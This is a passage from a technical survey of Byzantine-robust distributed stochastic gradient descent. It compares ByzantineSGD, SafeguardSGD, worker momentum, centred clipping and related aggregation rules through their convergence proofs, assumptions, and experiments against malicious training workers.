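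The same limit applies to a worker that the server removes during training, because its totals were acceptable in its last round in the set. The server therefore doesn't have to undo past updates or restart training when it discovers an attacker. Alistarh and colleagues point out that restarting with the remaining workers each time would greatly increase the total work.

Without the test on individual gradients, a worker could send an error hundreds of times larger than V in one round and the opposite error soon afterwards. The errors would cancel in its totals, but the model would have swung back and forth. The test requires each gradient to be within 4V of g_med, which is within 3V of the true gradient, so an accepted gradient is wrong by at most 7V. The published proof uses 32α²V² for the resulting contribution to the variance, while an error of 7V gives 98α²V². The difference again affects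 only a constant.

### How fast training converges

Alistarh and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − p, the average of the points the model visits has an excess loss of at most a constant times

LD²/T + DV√C/√(mT) + αDV√C/√T.

L measures how quickly the gradient can change from one point to another. LD²/T is the usual error of gradient descent and remains even if every gradient is exact. DV√C/√(mT) comes from noise in the honest workers' gradients and, apart from the logarithm, is the same as in ordinary SGD with m workers. Only αDV√C/√T comes from the Byzantine workers. It is zero if there are none, and otherwise it falls as training continues.

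If L, D and V are treated as constants, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the minimum is about

1/ε + 1/(mε²) + α²/ε².

For 100 workers and a small ε, noise in the honest workers' gradients accounts for 0.01/ε² rounds. If ten of the workers are Byzantine, they add another 0.01/ε², which doubles the training time. Twenty add 0.04/ε² and make training five times as long as it would be with none, and forty make it 17 times as long. Even with forty attackers, the hundred workers are roughly six times as fast as a single honest worker, which would need about 1/ε² rounds. Adding workers stops helping much once m exceeds about 1/α², which is 100 workers if a tenth are Byzantine and 25 if a fifth are, because averaging over more workers reduces the honest noise but not the bias from a fixed fraction of colluders who all skew their gradients in the same direction.

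These comparisons leave out constants and logarithmic factors, which are substantial. With D = V = 1, 100 workers and ten attackers, if the loss is smooth enough to allow the best step size, the published theorem guarantees an excess loss of at most about 0.2 after 10,000 rounds and 0.02 after a million. The two corrections to the proof raise these bounds by roughly a fifth.

The Byzantine term is proportional to α because the noise is assumed to be bounded. Dorfman and colleagues note that the general class of robust aggregation rules gives an error proportional to √(α/T) at best, compared with α/√T here. If one worker in a hundred is Byzantine, √α is ten times α, and reaching the same error takes a hundred times as many rounds. The square root comes from limiting only the variance. In the two-world example, this let the attackers move the average by σ√α with errors that looked like rare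 honest noise. If honest noise never exceeds V, errors that look like noise can move the average by at most about αV.

### Why no algorithm can avoid the α² term

Alistarh and colleagues also prove that the term α²/ε² is unavoidable. Their proof uses a model with one parameter x between −D and D, whose loss is a straight line with a slope of either ε/D or −ε/D. The minimum is at −D if the line rises and at D if it falls, and any point on the wrong side of zero has an excess loss of at least ε. An algorithm must therefore work out whether the line rises or falls to get an excess loss below ε.

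Each honest gradient equals the slope plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation V. After T rounds, one worker's complete history separates the two cases by 2ε√T/(DV) standard deviations. With D = V = 1 and ε = 0.01, the separation is 0.2 after 100 rounds and 2 after 10,000. Two bell curves with centres about α standard deviations apart overlap except for a part of order α. Byzantine workers can fill in that part with invented histories, so that the full set of workers looks the same in both cases. An algorithm can tell the cases apart only once the separation exceeds a constant times α, which requires at least on the order of α²D²V²/ε² rounds.

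The argument applies to every algorithm, even one that stores every gradient with its sender's name. Keeping records can remove the lasting error of Theorem II, but it cannot stop attackers from slowing training. The proof covers Byzantine fractions below 0.1, but larger fractions cannot be easier, since some attackers can choose to behave honestly. The proof also uses normally distributed noise, which is unbounded, but Alistarh and colleagues show that this changes the result only by a logarithmic factor.

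The comparison with memoryless rules is clearest for strongly convex losses, whose curvature is at least μ everywhere. In this case, the server runs ByzantineSGD several times, starting each run from the previous answer and halving D. Up to logarithmic factors, Byzantine workers then add α²V²/(με) to the number of rounds, so after T rounds the remaining error is of order α²V²/(μT). By contrast, the error of order δσ²/μ in Theorem II does not shrink as T grows. Each run starts with all m workers, including any removed in the previous run.

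### What the guarantee assumes

| Premise | Why the guarantee needs it |
|---|---|
| The loss is convex | Otherwise the inner product of the gradient with x_k − x* does not limit the excess loss |
| The same workers stay Byzantine | Each attacker then has one allowance for error over the whole run |
| Every worker takes part in every round | Totals are comparable only if they cover the same rounds |
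| All workers sample from the same data distribution | Honest totals then all stay near the same B* |
| Honest noise never exceeds V | All three thresholds depend on V |
| Honest workers form a majority | Otherwise attackers can control the reference values |

ByzantineSGD requires the overall loss to be convex, even if the loss on a single example is not. Linear and logistic regression meet this requirement, but neural networks do not. Allen-Zhu and colleagues found that a simple attack defeats ByzantineSGD on neural networks. Their algorithm, SafeguardSGD, is designed for non-convex losses.

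The bound on noise is harder to check in practice. Alistarh and colleagues note that it holds if the gradient on every example has a limited length, a common assumption in optimisation theory. Karimireddy and colleagues object to the same assumption in SafeguardSGD because it is unlikely to hold and excludes even normally distributed noise. Normal noise is a minor problem, however. Allen-Zhu and colleagues state that their results still hold, up to logarithmic factors, if the probability of noise longer than r is at most 2 exp(−r²/(2V²)). The longest of a million such noise vectors is likely to be only a few times V in length, so a server could use a somewhat larger bound.

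Heavy-tailed noise, in which very large values are rare but not negligible, is much harder to handle. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of a distribution where the chance of a value above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. Its mean is 1.5 and its standard deviation is 0.87. If honest gradients follow this distribution, the largest of the million gradients that 100 workers send in 10,000 rounds will typically be around 100. Setting V = 100 to protect honest workers raises the shift that an attacker can add in every round from 0.18 to 18, about 21 standard deviations. With V = 1, any gradient above about 7.3 fails the test against g_med. An honest worker sends one about every 380 rounds, so even with no attackers present, the server would have removed roughly 93 per cent of the honest workers after 1,000 rounds. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, noise is nearly normal in standard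 image recognition with large batches, but heavy tails are typical of language tasks and unbalanced datasets.

The assumptions about identity, attendance and data let one running total fairly represent one worker. Without them, a worker that behaves well for 5,000 rounds and then turns Byzantine can still drift by the full permitted amount before it is removed. An honest worker that misses rounds falls behind the others' totals, and one with unusual data drifts away from them in a straight line, as an attacker would. Permanent removal is also reasonable only under these assumptions. If every Byzantine worker is Byzantine throughout, the server loses nothing by permanently discarding its gradients, but a worker that sent bad gradients because of a temporary fault could have contributed useful ones later.

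## Limited windows and second chances: SafeguardSGD

SafeguardSGD extends ByzantineSGD's running totals to neural networks. Allen-Zhu, his two ByzantineSGD co-authors and a fourth researcher presented it at the ICLR conference in 2021. The server still sums each worker's gradients and removes workers whose sums stray too far, but it resets the sums to zero after a limited window. In one variant, it also readmits every removed worker at the end of a window.

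### Why one long record fails on a neural network

ByzantineSGD sets a single limit on each worker's total error over the whole run. On a convex loss, the timing of the errors matters little, because the total harm has the same limit whenever they occur. In a neural network, however, a burst of bad gradients can move the parameters to a region from which training doesn't recover, even if the worker behaves perfectly in every other round.

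Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested an attack on this weakness with ten workers, four of them Byzantine. They first ran ordinary SGD to measure how far an honest worker's total strays over a full run, since the removal threshold has to be at least that large. The attackers then strayed that far in only five consecutive epochs (passes over the training data) by multiplying their gradients by −5. Averaging these four gradients with six honest ones gives −1.4 times the honest gradient, so each update pushes the model towards higher loss with 1.4 times the normal step. When the attack came in the first 75 epochs, the parameters overflowed within one epoch. When it came late in training, after two cuts in the step size, accuracy fell to 11 per cent within two epochs and never recovered above 40 per cent.

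The attack targets the test on accumulated gradients. ByzantineSGD also tests each new gradient on its own, and that test might have caught some gradients five times their normal length.

### Two sums for each worker

SafeguardSGD uses a short window of T_0 rounds and a long window of T_1 rounds, with a distance limit for each, h_0 and h_1. All m workers start in the candidate good set. Each round then runs as follows:

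1. The server sends the model to the workers in the set, and each returns a gradient.
2. The server divides each gradient by the number of workers in the set and adds the result to two sums for that worker. B_i covers the current short window and A_i the current long one.
3. For the short window, the server picks as its reference any worker whose sum lies within h_0 of more than m/2 of the sums. It does the same for the long window with h_1. These references stand in for a median, which has no single natural definition for vectors.
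4. A worker stays in the set for the next round only if its sums lie within 2h_0 and 2h_1 of the two references.
5. The server averages the gradients from this round's set, adds a little random noise and moves the model in the opposite direction.

In SafeguardSGD, A_i and B_i are both sums of gradients, whereas in ByzantineSGD A_i was a single number built from inner products. The server chooses its references only from workers still in the set, so a removed colluder cannot supply one. The extra work is proportional to the number of workers times the number of parameters, which is little more than ordinary averaging needs.

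### What the short window contributes

On a non-convex loss, the proof has to show that the loss keeps falling. If g_t is the true gradient in round t and e_t is the error in the server's average, one step of size γ lowers the loss by about

γ|g_t|² + γ g_t · e_t,

leaving out terms of order γ². Attackers want e_t to point against g_t so that the second term becomes negative. The server can't test for this directly, because it doesn't know g_t.

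The proof instead compares g_t with the gradient at the start of the window. The difference between them depends on how far the model has moved since then, and part of that movement comes from earlier errors. In the simplest case, with a curvature of 1 in every direction, these earlier errors contribute harm of

γ² Σ e_k · e_t, summed over all pairs with k < t,

which equals ½γ²(|Σ e_t|² − Σ |e_t|²). The harm is therefore small if the errors have a small sum, and this is exactly what the limit on B_i enforces. The inner products that ByzantineSGD needed become unnecessary.

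The comparison works only while the model stays fairly close to where it was when the window began, so the window T_0 is about 1/γ rounds long. Allen-Zhu and colleagues then apply the argument to each short window in turn.

### Saddle points and the long window

A small gradient doesn't guarantee a good model. At a saddle point the gradient is zero, but the loss still falls in some directions. Plain gradient descent can stall there, so SafeguardSGD adds random noise to each step to push the model away from the saddle point.

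If the loss curves downward with strength δ in some direction, a small displacement in that direction grows by a factor of about 1 + γδ per round. Escaping therefore takes around 1/(γδ) rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 1/δ times as long as the short window. Byzantine workers could push the model back throughout the escape, and their short-window sums would restart several times during it. The long window limits their total push over the full period.

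In the proof, Allen-Zhu and colleagues compare two runs that share all their random noise, except that the noise along the escape direction has opposite signs. The gap between the runs grows exponentially, so with probability at least 0.98, at least one of them leaves the saddle point. Since the two runs are equally likely, they conclude that a single run makes substantial progress during one long window with probability at least 0.45.

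The server needs neither the noise nor the second window if the goal is only to reach a point where the gradient is small. Bulusu and colleagues had reached this easier goal with similar filters, but they also assumed that one worker was known to be honest.

### How many rounds it needs

The theorem promises an approximate local minimum, where the gradient is no longer than ε and the loss curves downward by at most √ε in any direction. With the smoothness constants and V set to 1, the number of rounds is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

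T = d(f(x_0) − min f)(α² + 1/m)/ε⁴.

Here d is the number of parameters and f(x_0) − min f is how far the loss can fall from its starting value. With high probability, a constant fraction of the points visited during those rounds meet both conditions. If only a small gradient is required, the factor d disappears.

That simpler version follows from a calculation. Each round lowers the loss by about γ|g_t|², while honest noise and surviving attackers can add back about γ²(α² + 1/m). To bring the gradient down to ε, the server therefore needs a step size of about ε²/(α² + 1/m). Each round then lowers the loss by about γε², and dividing the total possible decrease in the loss by this amount gives the bound.

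The factor α² + 1/m also appeared in the convex case. With ten workers, four of them Byzantine, it is 0.26, compared with 0.1 when all ten are honest, so the attackers make the bound 2.6 times larger. The full bound is useless as a forecast for neural networks because it also includes the factor d, which is about 270,000 for ResNet-20, the network in the experiments.

The windows are much shorter than the run. For a run of T rounds, Dorfman and colleagues give the long window as order T^(5/8), compared with T for ByzantineSGD. Ignoring constants, a million-round run would have a long window of about 5,600 rounds and a short one of about 1,000.

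### Resetting the candidate good set

The sums restart at every window boundary, but in the basic algorithm a removed worker never returns. The variant with resets puts all m workers back in the candidate good set at the end of each long window. The guarantee still holds because the proof treats each long window separately and requires only that every honest worker be in the set when the window begins.

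Resets help a worker with a temporary fault. If a machine fails for ten epochs and then recovers, the server can use its data again from the next window boundary. Resets also allow an honest worker and a Byzantine one to swap places between windows without either inheriting the other's record. Dorfman and colleagues object that such changes need not happen only at window boundaries.

The same reset also lets a caught attacker back in. Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested this with the variance attack, the small coordinated shift that Baruch and colleagues devised. Accuracy fell each time the attackers returned and recovered after the server removed them again, and the final accuracy remained good. In the main experiments, the server caught these attackers within 150 rounds, or 5 per cent of a 3,000-round window, so they did damage only briefly.

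An attacker that stays below the threshold benefits from short records even if the server never readmits anyone. Its error allowance is proportional to the square root of the window length, and it gets a new allowance in every window. In a run of a million rounds with windows of 5,600, the allowances add up to about 13 times what a single record of the whole run would permit. The longer record is still worse for a neural network because, although it permits less total error, the attacker can introduce all of it at once, as the burst attack shows.

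### The 2021 experiments

Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Four of the ten workers were Byzantine. Every worker computed its gradient from ten images, so an epoch took 500 rounds. The two-window version used windows of one and six epochs, and a simpler version used a single window of three epochs. Both left out the added noise. The researchers ran each method with three different initial step sizes and kept the best test accuracy.

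The table gives these accuracies for CIFAR-10, in per cent. Training on the honest workers alone reached 91.7.

| Attack | Safeguard, one window | Safeguard, two windows | Zeno | Krum | Geometric median | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance attack, shift of 0.3 standard deviations | 92.0 | 91.8 | 33.4 | 21.5 | 22.0 | 21.4 |
| Gradient with its sign flipped | 91.9 | 92.1 | 22.4 | 57.0 | 59.7 | 22.0 |
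| Gradient computed from false labels | 92.3 | 92.4 | 91.7 | 83.2 | 83.1 | 31.9 |
| Gradient from 1,000 rounds earlier | 91.6 | 91.4 | 77.3 | 61.8 | 74.4 | 29.4 |
| Gradient times −0.6 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 74.5 | 12.5 | 23.1 | 21.4 |
| Gradient times −0.7 | 91.2 | 92.1 | 33.4 | 15.2 | 20.0 | 21.6 |

The variance attack gave the clearest result. On CIFAR-100, SafeguardSGD kept 68 per cent accuracy under it, while no rival exceeded 11 per cent.

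Some of the other high scores did not come from detecting attackers. The server caught none of the workers that sent old gradients or used false labels, so it averaged the gradients from all ten workers. That worked well because neither attack does much harm. The rival methods lost accuracy mainly by discarding useful gradients. Under the sign-flipping attack, plain averaging scored 81.4 per cent, well above Krum and both medians.

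Zeno's results depend heavily on how the server tests gradients. The server estimated how much each gradient would lower the loss, subtracted a small penalty for the gradient's length and averaged the six highest-scoring gradients. But it used only ten images for the estimate, too few to tell reliably whether a worker had flipped its gradient's sign. With false labels, Zeno could not separate Byzantine workers from honest ones and in effect averaged the gradients of six random workers. With old gradients, it did slightly worse than chance, choosing each Byzantine worker 63 per cent of the time and each honest one 58 per cent.

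The comparison also put the memoryless rules at a disadvantage. Krum's guarantee doesn't cover four Byzantine workers out of ten, although Krum still scored only 22.4 per cent under the variance attack with three. The batches of ten images made gradients very noisy, and no worker used momentum. The coordinate-wise median did far better against the same type of attack in Yang and colleagues' tests, which combined momentum with much larger batches.

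### An attack fitted to the threshold

The last two rows of the table show attacks that Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed against their own method. Each Byzantine worker reverses its gradient and tries to shrink it just enough to avoid removal. When the attackers multiplied their gradients by −0.6, the server caught none of them, and accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 8 points, to 60 per cent, on CIFAR-100. When they multiplied by −0.7, the version with two windows caught one, two and four attackers in its three CIFAR-10 runs, and accuracy recovered.

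The damage was limited because six honest gradients and four scaled by −0.6 average to 0.36 times the honest gradient, so the model still moves in the right direction, but by about a third of the normal distance. In an earlier set of runs with a factor of −0.4, SafeguardSGD had almost no advantage over Zeno. It scored 88.3 per cent with two windows and 87.5 with one, while Zeno scored 87.7.

### Setting the threshold in practice

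The theoretical thresholds would have been useless in these experiments. With ten workers and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the constants in the proof allow a worker's sum to stray about 3,690 V/m from the reference by the end of a 3,000-round window. If a worker made an error of length V in the same direction every round, its sum would be only about 3,000 V/m away by then, so the server would never remove it.

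In their first version, Allen-Zhu and colleagues set the thresholds from a trial run of 20 epochs. The trial needs honest workers, since attackers could inflate the distances and so loosen the thresholds. The later version replaced the trial with an automatic rule. For each worker, the server finds the distance within which just over half of the sums lie. It takes the worker with the smallest such distance as the reference, and removes any worker whose sum is at least 1.5 times that distance from the reference's. The distance can't fall below 5, which the researchers chose to match the length of an early gradient in this network.

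This rule easily distinguished the variance attackers from honest workers. After 100 rounds, the sums of any two honest workers were between 5.3 and 6.3 apart, while a Byzantine sum was at least 12.5 from any honest one. A simple calculation gives nearly the same ratio. If the noise in one gradient has a typical length of 1, two honest sums should be about √200 ≈ 14 apart after 100 rounds. An attacker's shift of 0.3 per round adds up to 30, which puts the attacker's sum about 32 from an honest one.

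### A worker that turns bad late

A worker can also build up a good record before it attacks. Allen-Zhu and colleagues had Byzantine workers behave honestly for half an epoch (250 rounds) and then begin the variance attack. From then on, the workers' distance from the reference grew in proportion to t instead of √t, and the server soon detected them.

A worker that behaves well until late in a window can still attack for longer before it is removed, because the removal distance grows with √t. With the automatic rule and the same shift of 0.3, a rough calculation suggests that a worker could attack for about the last 290 rounds of a 3,000-round window before the long sum exposed it. The short sum, which covers only 500 rounds, would expose it after about 125 rounds of attack.

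The attacker could respond by attacking only in the last 125 rounds of every short window. Its short sum would stay just under the limit, but the long sum adds up the bursts, and by the same calculation the server would remove the worker during the second burst. Apart from their roles in the proof, the short window therefore limits bursts in practice, and the long window limits how often they can be repeated.

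### Objections to hard removal

Karimireddy and colleagues raised several objections to SafeguardSGD in work published the same year. The first is that its theory assumes a hard bound on noise. As with ByzantineSGD, the theory can be extended to normally distributed noise but not to heavy-tailed noise.

A second objection is that permanent removal is risky, while resets make the result sensitive to the length of the window. In theory, honest workers avoid removal with high probability, but only if the assumptions hold, and the threshold used in practice is far tighter than the one in the proof. Allen-Zhu and colleagues used the same windows against every attack, but they tested only one network on two closely related datasets, so this is weak evidence that the same windows would work for other tasks.

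Karimireddy and colleagues also objected that SafeguardSGD needed different thresholds for different attacks, even though an attacker can change its method after the server has set the thresholds. They were citing the first version of the paper, and the automatic rule largely answers this objection.

The server updates the model with the current set of workers and removes workers only from the next round, so every attacker gets at least one gradient into the average. Karimireddy and colleagues exploited this in their most damaging test, where four of ten workers sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 100 million, either in the first round or in round 2,000. One such round ruined the training beyond recovery, while centred clipping withstood it easily. Allen-Zhu and colleagues assume in their theory that no Byzantine gradient is wrong by more than V, and justify this by saying that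 the server can add a check on individual gradients like the one in ByzantineSGD. Their published algorithm leaves out that check. The simple fix is to add it before the model update.

### Later tests

More recently, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator* (Argyrou, Bahroun and colleagues, 2026) tested SafeguardSGD with five clients, one of them malicious. The clients trained the final layers of an image-recognition network to detect indoor fires. The windows were 10 and 30 rounds long. The table shows balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to images with and without fire, and the average round in which SafeguardSGD removed the attacker.

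| Attack | Krum | Centred clipping | SafeguardSGD | Removal round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | not reported | 95.8% | none |
| Gradient with its sign flipped | 96.0% | 95.0% | 95.5% | 3.0 |
| Gradient scaled | 96.1% | 96.7% | 95.7% | 2.0 |
| Random noise | 96.1% | 95.6% | 95.5% | 1.0 |
| Gradient times 0.5 | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.5% | 16.7 |
| Gradient times −0.1 | 95.9% | 95.4% | 95.5% | 6.3 |

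SafeguardSGD removed the attacker in every case, but this made little difference to accuracy. It had the highest accuracy only against the client that sent half its gradient, and then by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Argyrou and colleagues describe this attack as a partial inversion, but half a gradient still points in the right direction, and with five clients it shortens the average step by only 10 per cent. When the client instead shrank its gradient by 20 per cent or less, the server never removed it within 100 rounds, and accuracy hardly changed. The trial therefore confirms that the sums can identify a persistent attacker in a few rounds, but not that removing it was necessary. It involved only one attacker, which never changed its behaviour and had nobody to collude with.

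The same trial moved the server's role to a different client each round and passed the sums along with it. Removing the attacker took about as long as with a fixed server, so the sums survived the handovers. However, the server can no longer be assumed trustworthy under this arrangement, and in one case the attacker briefly held the role before being removed.

SafeguardSGD is no longer the usual starting point for new defences. By 2024, Dorfman and colleagues described worker momentum as the leading approach. *Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives* (Murata, Niwa and colleagues, 2024) combines worker momentum with the kind of distance test that ByzantineSGD introduced. In Momentum Screening, each worker sends a running average of its gradients, and the server keeps every vector that lies within a set distance of at least half of all the vectors. The server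 repeats the test from scratch each round, so no worker is expelled permanently and no reset is needed. The set distance can also allow for differences between workers' data, which SafeguardSGD's theory does not. But Murata and colleagues still assume noise without heavy tails, and in practice the server needs a schedule for reducing the distance during training.

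## Averaging each worker's gradients over time: worker momentum

ByzantineSGD and SafeguardSGD use past gradients to decide which workers to expel. With worker momentum, each worker instead sends a running average of its own gradients in place of its newest gradient, and the server combines these averages with a robust rule such as the median. The server never expels a worker, so an honest worker can't be removed after a run of unlucky gradients, but Byzantine workers also remain throughout training. The averaging protects training by making honest messages so similar that a false message must be close to them to avoid standing out.

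### How much noise the average removes

In each round, worker i computes a stochastic gradient g_i and updates its average u_i:

u_i ← a g_i + (1 − a) u_i.

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the newest gradient. In most papers, β stands for 1 − a, so a momentum of 0.9 means a = 0.1. A gradient from k rounds ago has weight a(1 − a)^k.

Suppose the model stays fixed and the noise in each gradient is independent with variance σ². The variance of the noise in u_i is then the sum of the squared weights times σ²:

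a²σ²(1 + (1 − a)² + (1 − a)⁴ + …) = σ² a/(2 − a).

For a = 0.1, the standard deviation falls to about 23 per cent of its original value, and for a = 0.01 to about 7 per cent. Plain averages of 19 and 199 gradients, respectively, would give the same reductions, but here each worker computes only one gradient per round. The reduction takes time to build up. If a = 0.01 and the average starts from a single gradient, the standard deviation is still 37 per cent of its original value after 100 rounds.

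Averaging does not shrink a constant shift, because the weights add up to one. An attacker's shift of 0.2 standard deviations is hard to see among raw gradients, but among averages with a = 0.01 it amounts to 2.8 of their standard deviations. To stay as well hidden as before, the attacker must reduce the shift to about 0.014 standard deviations of the raw gradients. The lasting excess loss grows with the square of the shift, so it falls to about half a per cent of its former size.

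The two-world example shows why Theorem II does not apply. In the noisy world, every worker's average settles near x − 0.316, so the median is close to the true gradient. In the attacked world, nine-tenths of the averages equal x, so the median is x. The median is now almost exactly right in both worlds because each average combines one worker's gradients from different rounds.

The server could also keep the averages itself by storing one vector per worker, but this would not restrict attackers any further. A Byzantine worker can set its average to any vector v by sending (v − (1 − a)u_i)/a as its gradient, where u_i is its previous average and a is the weight on the new gradient. Its past gradients therefore don't limit what its average can be, and a worker that has sent false gradients for 1,000 rounds can pass as honest in the next.

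It matters that the averaging over time comes before the robust rule. The order makes no difference with a plain mean, but a median of raw gradients may let a small shift through, and averaging the medians afterwards removes the noise but not the shift.

*Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2021) tested worker momentum in 736 training configurations, with two attacks and six defences, and ran each configuration five times. Where an attack had lowered the best accuracy by at least 20 per cent, worker momentum consistently raised it, and recovered at least 20 per cent in more than 60 per cent of these cases.

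### The cost of using old gradients

The model changes during training, so u_i contains gradients the worker computed at earlier models. Their average age is (1 − a)/a rounds, which is 9 rounds for a = 0.1 and 99 for a = 0.01. If the loss is ½x² and the model moves by 0.01 per round, the average lags behind the current gradient by 0.09 for a = 0.1 and by 0.99 for a = 0.01. Stronger averaging therefore requires smaller steps. Karimireddy and colleagues set a = 8Lγ in their analysis, where L measures how quickly the gradient can change and γ is the step size. With a = 0.01, the step size is 1/(800L).

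Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, separate the two effects. *Drift* is the distance between one honest worker's average and the mean of all honest averages, and *deviation* is the distance between that mean and the true gradient. Drift decreases and deviation increases as *a* gets smaller. Attackers can exploit drift, since it determines how far a false message can stray unnoticed. Deviation slows or misdirects training even when every worker is honest.

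Momentum-based variance reduction corrects for the age of the gradients. Each worker evaluates its current batch at both the new model x_t and the previous one, and uses the difference to bring its old average up to date:

u_i ← a g_i(x_t) + (1 − a)(u_i + g_i(x_t) − g_i(x_{t−1})).

This takes two gradient computations per round, and the proof assumes that the gradients of individual batches, not just the true gradient, change smoothly. But Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient then falls in proportion to 1/T^(2/3) instead of 1/√T. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) presents a more recent variant that combines variance reduction with compressed messages and a second stage of averaging over time.

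### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues paired worker momentum with a new aggregation rule, centred clipping. The server starts from a reference point v, normally the previous round's result, and replaces it with

v + (1/m) Σ (u_i − v) · min(1, τ/|u_i − v|).

A worker within distance τ of v has the same influence as in a plain average. A worker farther away still moves the result in its own direction, but only as much as if it were at distance τ. Suppose v = 2, τ = 2 and the workers send −46, 1, 2 and 3, where −46 comes from an attacker. Their differences from v are −48, −1, 0 and 1, and clipping changes the first to −2. The differences then average −0.5, so the result is 1.5. The result would be the same if the attacker sent −46 million.

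The server can repeat the step, each time starting from the latest result. If the expected squared distance between any two honest vectors is at most ρ², and at most a tenth of the workers are Byzantine, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that after l steps the expected squared error is at most

3(9.7α)^l × (the initial squared error) + 4,000αρ².

The first term shrinks with each step as long as α is below 1/9.7, or about 10.3 per cent. The second term remains, and at α = 0.1 it equals 400ρ², while a single honest worker picked at random would have an expected squared error of at most ρ². The bound is therefore far too loose to predict the error in practice, and Karimireddy and colleagues state that they did not try to optimise the constants. The bound is useful because its second term scales with ρ², which worker momentum reduces.

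Clipping also helps with uneven honest data, even without momentum. In one test, 16 honest workers trained on MNIST, computing each gradient from one image. Each digit was half as common as the one before. Models trained with Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median reached at most 75 per cent accuracy because they learned only the two most common digits, which together made up 75 per cent of the data. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean avoided this problem because they let rare gradients influence the result.

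### Convergence without a hard noise bound

The main convergence theorem covers worker momentum with any aggregation rule whose expected squared error is at most a constant times αρ². Leaving out constants, it guarantees that the squared length of the gradient, averaged over the run, is at most of order

√(σ²(1/m + α)/T).

This falls to zero as training gets longer, so the lasting error disappears. The server must choose *T* in advance and make *a* proportional to 1/√*T*, so that the noise in honest messages also vanishes as *T* grows. If *a* stayed fixed, some noise would remain, and attackers could use it to disguise their messages.

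The theorem assumes only that the noise has bounded variance, whereas ByzantineSGD and SafeguardSGD need the hard bound V. It therefore allows the heavy-tailed noise that can make ByzantineSGD expel most honest workers. However, its bound has a factor of α where the earlier methods have α². With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, 1/m + α is 0.11, while SafeguardSGD's 1/m + α² is 0.02. By these bounds, again ignoring constants, worker momentum needs about 5.5 times as many rounds to reach an equally small gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues note that the dependence on α cannot improve under the weaker noise assumption.

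Their theorem is also weaker than SafeguardSGD's, because it guarantees only a small gradient, which can occur at a saddle point. The theorem still requires the same workers to be Byzantine throughout.

### The 2021 experiments

Karimireddy and colleagues again trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers to test worker momentum. They compared β = 0, 0.9 and 0.99 under four attacks: flipped bits, flipped labels, Baruch and colleagues' small shift, and an attack by Xie and colleagues in which Byzantine workers send a small negative multiple of the honest average. Momentum generally improved every robust rule, especially against the last two attacks. Centred clipping gave the best results in almost every test, and under those two attacks it nearly matched the accuracy of training without attackers. As before, it is unclear whether five or eleven workers were Byzantine.

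In a further test without momentum, centred clipping reached good accuracy with radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 and with one, three or five steps per round. Karimireddy and colleagues take this as evidence that the settings need little tuning. But Allen-Zhu and colleagues report that an early gradient in the same network has a length of about 5, so a radius of 1,000 would rarely have clipped anything, making the rule almost a plain average. The good result may therefore be due more to the attacks doing little harm to averaging than to clipping.

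### Other robust rules: RESAM

Farhadkhani and colleagues criticised centred clipping on two grounds. Its guarantee covers only about a tenth of the workers being Byzantine, and choosing the radius requires knowing the variance of the gradient noise. Their framework, RESAM (resilient averaging of momentums), combines worker momentum with any rule that meets a simple condition: the distance between its output and the honest mean must be at most λ times the largest distance between two honest vectors. The coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and a variant of Krum all qualify. With h honest workers, the average squared gradient is then at most of order

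√(σ²(1/h + λ²h)/T).

This also falls to zero, for any Byzantine minority. The proof needs the same limit on variance as Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem.

The choice of rule affects how fast the bound falls. When there are few attackers, adding workers improves the bound for the trimmed mean but worsens it for the Krum variant and the two medians, which output a central value rather than an average of the trusted messages. *Minimum diameter averaging* has the smallest λ. It averages the m − b vectors that lie closest together, and finding them can require checking every possible group of that size. With 25 workers, there are 53,130 such groups if five are Byzantine and about 4.5 million if eleven are.

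Farhadkhani and colleagues used 7,560 training runs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images to test six rules that meet the condition. With β at 0.99 and five Byzantine workers (out of 15 on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-10), these rules came close to the accuracy of attack-free training. Without momentum, the Baruch attack could do serious damage. Momentum alone was not enough, since a rule that fails the condition did equally badly on CIFAR-10 with and without it.

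With centred clipping, raising β from 0 to 0.99 helped against the Baruch attack but sharply lowered accuracy when attackers flipped labels, although the rule could do well at β = 0.9. One possible reason for these mixed results is a poorly matched clipping radius, since the theory requires the radius to change with the amount of momentum.

### An attack on the reference point

Centred clipping is also vulnerable because attackers may be able to work out its reference point. In *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) assumed that Byzantine clients know the training data and the learning rate, and can therefore estimate the previous round's result. They designed an attack that positions false messages relative to that result so that clipping does not neutralise them. In image-classification tests, the attack lowered accuracy by up to 33 per cent,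 and it also worked against the trimmed mean and the geometric median.

This does not contradict the theorem for centred clipping, which permits a large error and applies only when there are few attackers. But it shows that good results against the Baruch and Xie attacks were weak evidence of security, because neither attack targeted the reference point. Özfatura and colleagues proposed a new defence that takes about as much computation as centred clipping, and reported that it withstood their own attack and the existing ones.

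Later work does not always pair worker momentum with centred clipping. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) use a form of geometric median instead, and point out that the analysis of centred clipping needs a clipping radius matched to the spread of honest messages.

### Nesterov momentum at the server

*A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* moves the momentum back to the server. Workers send ordinary gradients and keep nothing between rounds, which suits devices that take part irregularly. The server applies a robust rule to obtain g, updates z ← βz + g, and changes the model by −γ(βz + g). The vector z contains past aggregates but no information about individual workers, so Theorem II still applies.

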